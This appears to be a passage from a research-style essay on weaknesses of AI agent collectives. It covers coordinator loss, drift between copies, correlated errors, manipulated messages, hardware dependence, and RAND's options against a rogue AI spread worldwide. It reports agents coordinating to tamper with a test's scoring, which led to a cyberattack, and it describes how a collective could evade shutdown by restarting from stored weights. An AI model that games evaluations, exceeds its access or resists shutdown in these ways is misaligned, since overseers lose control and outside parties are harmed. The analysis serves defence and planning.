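If the coordinator disappears, any remaining copy can do its work, whereas few armies have junior officers who could all do their commander's job. But the replacement also needs the plan, and the other copies have to accept it as coordinator.

The plan is the easier part to recover. If the coordinator saves its notes to a shared database every ten minutes, an attack at a random moment destroys an average of about five minutes of its decisions. If the plan existed only in the coordinator's working text, a new copy of the coordinator would have to reconstruct it from what the other agents remember of their orders.

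Choosing a replacement leader is harder because the copies are all equally suitable. People in a leaderless group can go by rank, age or who speaks first. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports experiments with games that reward players for making the same choice or different ones. According to the summary in *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), the models kept choosing alike even when the game rewarded different choices, while human players varied theirs. Like the AI defenders that chased the same intruder, the copies might all volunteer to lead, or all wait for another to do so.

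Random choice helps less than one might expect. Suppose 999 helpers lose their lead and cannot consult each other, so each volunteers with a probability of 1 in 999:

chance of exactly one volunteer = (998/999)⁹⁹⁸ ≈ 0.37

There is also a 37% chance that nobody volunteers and a 26% chance that several do. If the helpers can see the result and try again, they need between two and three rounds on average. A list of successors avoids the problem if the copies can agree that the lead has gone.

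Killing the coordinator should therefore cost a prepared team minutes. An unprepared team might take much longer, but nobody has measured how long.

### Copies that lose touch with each other

Cutting the links between copies is a better way to exploit their differences. When the links fail, the copies may all have the same weights and instructions, but each has worked on a different part of the job. Sotala and Valpola (2012) noted that most earlier work assumed copied minds would share memories from before the copying but otherwise remain separate.

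Shulman expected experience to change the copies' values too. His remedy was to delete each copy after a limited time and start again from the saved original. This keeps the copies alike but erases whatever they have learned. If an isolated agent discovers that a bridge is down, its replacement has to discover it again. The agent could leave notes for its replacement, but those notes would also pass on some of its experience. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models given no memories, neutral memories or biased memories. Biased memories made the same model use its tools worse, even when they were a small share of the memories it retrieved.

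In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of long coding sessions on a model's behaviour. They took snapshots of a real session at 12 points. At each point they asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, then discarded the exchange so that it could not affect later answers. For comparison, they asked the model the same questions after meaningless text of the same length. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it matched the usual manner of an AI assistant.

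Of the 23 models tested, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session. A model might say it had no preferences when fresh but name Python after hours of debugging. The change often appeared by the first snapshot rather than gradually. One short reminder of how an assistant should behave reversed the change in nearly all the models that were given it.

This is good evidence that identical weights do not guarantee identical behaviour, but weak evidence that separated copies would develop different goals. The scores measured the models' manner, and a model that says it likes Python may still be pursuing the same goal. Ding and colleagues also found that text from unrelated sessions shifted the models by a similar amount. Copies that had all done long coding sessions might therefore change in similar ways and remain compatible.

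Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) describes how far a model's behaviour is from a reference model's with the equation

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + gₜ(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

where D is the distance after t turns of conversation, g is the systematic change in a turn, η is random variation and δ is the effect of corrections such as reminders. In the experiments, the distance fluctuated around a limit. As an invented example, suppose each turn adds 2 points of drift while the model also recovers 10% of its current distance. It settles at 20 points, where the two effects balance. However, two copies that are each 20 points from the original could be in the same place or 40 points apart, so a limit on drift does not by itself keep the copies together.

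Shared habits are another source of difference. In Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024), 24 copies of one model repeatedly met in random pairs and scored points if both picked the same name from a list of ten. Each agent remembered only its last five meetings. With most of the models, the group settled on one name within about 15 rounds, without a leader. Some names won more often than others, but the winner varied between runs. When the list was the whole alphabet, the groups consistently settled on "A", which individual agents already strongly preferred.

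If an attacker split such a group in two, both halves would probably keep their existing conventions, since Ashery and colleagues found that an established name persisted. They might still settle new questions differently. The damage would appear mostly when the halves tried to combine their work, and it would grow with the number of new questions each had settled alone. If the links were cut only briefly, the halves would have little time to diverge.

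If the copies do keep to their aim, cutting their links also works against the attacker by making it harder to tell them to stop, as with military units that nobody could recall.

### A message that fools every copy

If every copy receives the same statement of intent, they all receive any flaw in it and are likely to misread it in similar ways. An attacker who corrupts the messages can exploit this uniformity.

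Even models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a larger leaderboard the figures were 42% and 13%. Two closely related versions of Meta's Llama model matched on 97% of the questions they both got wrong, which is probably a better guide to how copies of a single model would behave.

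More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Mixing suppliers may therefore protect a collective less as models improve. The number of providers or model families in a system can overstate its real diversity, according to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026). *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which 12 models wrote programs for 224 problems. The programs tended to fail the same tests. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their mistakes had been independent.

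Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, put a figure on this limit. Suppose each of N agents departs from the correct action by an amount with variance σ², and the average correlation between two agents' departures is ρ. The variance of the group's average is then

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Adding agents shrinks the first term but not the second. In trading decisions by seven models, the variance was 0.021 for a single model and could not fall below 0.010 however many agents were added. The formula gives a variance of 0.0106 for a group of 20, and another 980 agents would reduce that by only about 5%. The limit would probably be higher for copies of one model.

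They also found that pairs of more capable models were more correlated. That result covers 21 pairs, but each of the seven models appears in six of them, so it is weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be.

The researchers then simulated a market in which AI traders replaced traders who bought and sold at random. With accurate information, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as the share of AI traders rose, so their similarity did no harm. In another test, every AI trader read eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high. In a market of only AI traders, the average pricing error was five to seven times the baseline. One model traded in the wrong direction more than half the time. The test was severe because the comments also told the traders to use the lower value, but it shows how one false claim can lead a whole population of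 agents to act against its own aim.

Uniformity can also protect a collective, because a message that fails to fool one copy will often fail with the others. The attacker's advantage is the chance to rehearse. Suppose a false message has a 5% chance of fooling a model, and the attacker has access to the same model. After trying 50 messages, the chance of finding at least one that works is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

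if the attempts are independent. That message may then work on many members of the collective. It may also fail, because agents in the middle of a job have different histories from the attacker's test copy. Here the drift that weakens coordination gives the collective some protection.

Designers can also add variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that a system combining several algorithms can perform at least as well as those algorithms used separately. An AI collective could have each agent consult several models before acting on a surprising order. This would take more computing power, and the evidence on shared mistakes suggests that the extra models would catch fewer errors than they would if their mistakes were independent.

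An attacker may need to control only a minority of the agents. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, simulated groups of 10,000 agents that had already agreed on one of two words. They then added committed agents that always used the other word, and looked for the smallest share that converted the whole group at least half the time. In the networks with the most uneven spread of links, the typical answer depended heavily on position:

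| Where the committed agents were | Share needed | Agents out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| At the best-connected points | 3% | 300 |
| At random | 16% | 1,600 |
| At the least-connected points | 35% | 3,500 |

A network without a leader can therefore still have a few positions worth capturing. However, these simulated agents had no stake in which word won. They also followed tables of probabilities drawn from four older models, with a memory of five interactions, so they could not consider why some agents never switched words. Persuading agents to abandon their goal should be harder than getting them to switch words, but this experiment cannot show how much harder.

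### The machines that copies run on

Lost copies are easy to replace only if there is hardware to run them, and Sotala pointed out that the available hardware limits the population of digital minds. Shulman's superorganism could withstand the loss of 90% of its members because he assumed that it would gain the means to build more computers. Without new computers, the collective would have a tenth of its former capacity until the shortage ended.

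Large models need specialised chips, electricity and cooling, and agents that rent these also need a working account with the supplier. Vox notes that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres, so the loss of one building would not stop them. But separate data centres can still share a point of failure. Recent cloud outages spread through services that had looked independent, and a single company can close an account that pays for machines on three continents.

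Suppose 1,000 agents run in five data centres, 200 in each, with no spare capacity. Cutting the power to one centre leaves 800 agents running and could reduce performance by a fifth. If that centre also held the only copy of the team's task list, the remaining agents would lose access to it, and coordinated work could stop altogether.

An AI collective can restart after its power is cut, because stored copies of the weights use no electricity and can run again whenever a person or another agent finds hardware for them. To end the collective permanently, an attacker must also find the stored copies, or keep control of enough hardware to prevent them from running.

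Disrupting a collective is much easier when one organisation owns everything. In July 2026, according to Passaro and colleagues, about 1,200 agents at OpenAI exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and worked together to tamper with the scoring of a test they were taking. This led to a successful cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI could presumably have stopped even this many coordinated agents by cutting off their access to its models, once it knew what they were doing. The case suggests that detecting such behaviour may be harder than stopping it.

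### Three ways to fight an AI spread around the world

The hardest case is an AI that has already copied itself to machines in many countries. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), RAND scientist Michael Vermeer examined what the United States could do about such an AI. He assumed that it threatens human well-being and the survival of the US government, and that it might be able to keep going without people to maintain it. He considered only technical measures that could work worldwide, at short notice and without other countries' consent.

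His most drastic option is an electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon exploded high above the Earth, which would create high voltages in wires on the ground. At the peak field of 50,000 volts per metre, an antenna one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts, which could destroy small components. But metal siding on a windowless building reduces the field inside to a tenth, and large computing facilities may be particularly well shielded.

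The area is a problem too. Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong field, above 75% of the peak, over about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land, which totals about 150 million square kilometres, would take

0.1 × 150,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 explosions

with pauses between them while the atmosphere recovered. For the plan to make sense, the pulse would have to damage the right electronics, the United States would need enough suitable weapons, and the AI would have to suffer more than the people fighting it. Other nuclear powers would also have to refrain from treating the explosions as the start of a war. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all of these conditions would hold.

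Shutting down the internet would attack the links between the collective's AIs. One way to do this would be for the biggest network operators to stop telling other networks how to reach them. But most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.

Another way would be to disable the 13 root servers at the top of DNS, the internet's address book. Twelve organisations run them, nine based in the United States, so Vermeer considers this more practical. Many other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI might also manage without DNS, which exists mainly because people remember names better than numbers.

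The last way is to disconnect the physical network, which has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. He considers complete disconnection within a useful time impossible because private links and satellites would remain.

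Even a successful shutdown would, in Vermeer's words, "contain, but not eradicate" the AI. It would stop the AI from spreading over the internet and keep distant copies from coordinating, but copies on working machines could keep running. Somebody would have to find and remove them one site at a time before the links came back.

The people doing this would have lost the internet too, so they would need other ways to share findings, agree on which sites to clear and warn each other about missed copies. The police who took down botnets could redirect infected machines to their own servers only because the internet was working. A shutdown would also disrupt hospitals, banks, power companies and armed forces. The agents, however, might all have had the same instructions before the links failed. For the first few days, the shutdown could harm the attackers' coordination more than the AI's.

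Vermeer's remaining option is to fight the AI with other AI. He describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Like a power cut, this would deny it resources, but one machine at a time. He also describes hunter/killer AI, which would search for the rogue AI and delete it. These tools would have an advantage if their makers could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to use whatever computing power it could find.

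These AI tools would be hard to control. A hunter AI may be too slow if it needs permission to act, but it could become a second rogue AI if it has complete freedom. Vermeer lists a kill switch as a desirable feature of digital vermin, but the rogue AI might find and use it. He still rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, although nobody has built them and he calls them highly speculative.

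He suggests that the three options might work best together, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and the electromagnetic pulse as a last resort. The order matters because the AI tools would spread over the same networks as their target. If the shutdown came first, they could reach only the machines on their own side of each break.

### Local options

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against an AI that has spread worldwide, and that prevention is therefore essential. This follows from his assumptions. He assumes that the AI can do without human maintainers, so it lacks one of the main weaknesses of present systems, whose chips and power stations need people to look after them. He also requires countermeasures to work worldwide, which excludes the more precise ones.

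The paper leaves out splitting networks into separate sections, cutting the power to data centres, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI. Vermeer says these may be critical parts of an overall strategy. Vermeer also says that if authorities know where the AI is, they would probably do better to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region than to use an electromagnetic pulse.

Local measures look most promising early, while the collective depends on a few known sites. They would do far less damage to everybody else than wider ones, and the authorities could reverse them if they turned out to be a mistake. They become harder as the number of sites grows, especially if some are in countries that won't cooperate. Vermeer argues that planning with other countries in advance would open up more of these options, since it removes the need to act alone.

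### Who to respond to

The United States would also have to realise that it was fighting an AI. RAND tested this in a two-hour exercise, which it ran four times with different participants over two months in 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played senior members of the National Security Council, which advises the president (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2025).

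In the first half, a huge cyberattack had struck vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. The participants did not know who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

What the participants wanted to do depended mainly on whom they blamed:

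| Suspected attacker | Preferred response |
|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to forestall Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| Rogue AI agents | Cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks |

Preparing for war with China would have made it very hard to get China's help against an AI, so a wrong guess in the first week could have ruined the right response a week later. A rogue AI could benefit from this confusion without causing it, because the governments involved already had reasons to suspect each other.

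The participants looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested better defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots and vehicles. They also realised they did not know which systems the government could shut down, which ones mattered most, or how it would work with the companies that ran them. In the second half, they wanted to understand the AI's motives so that they could communicate with it. An attack that cuts all the links could also prevent that communication.

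Many participants thought an effective response to rogue agents might be nearly impossible. This is weak evidence about how robust a real AI collective would be, because in the scenario the agents had already spread around the world. The exercise is better evidence about how people would respond. Experienced officials could not settle on a response without knowing who had attacked. They also concluded that the government needed a detailed plan, secure communications and backup systems for infrastructure before any such crisis.
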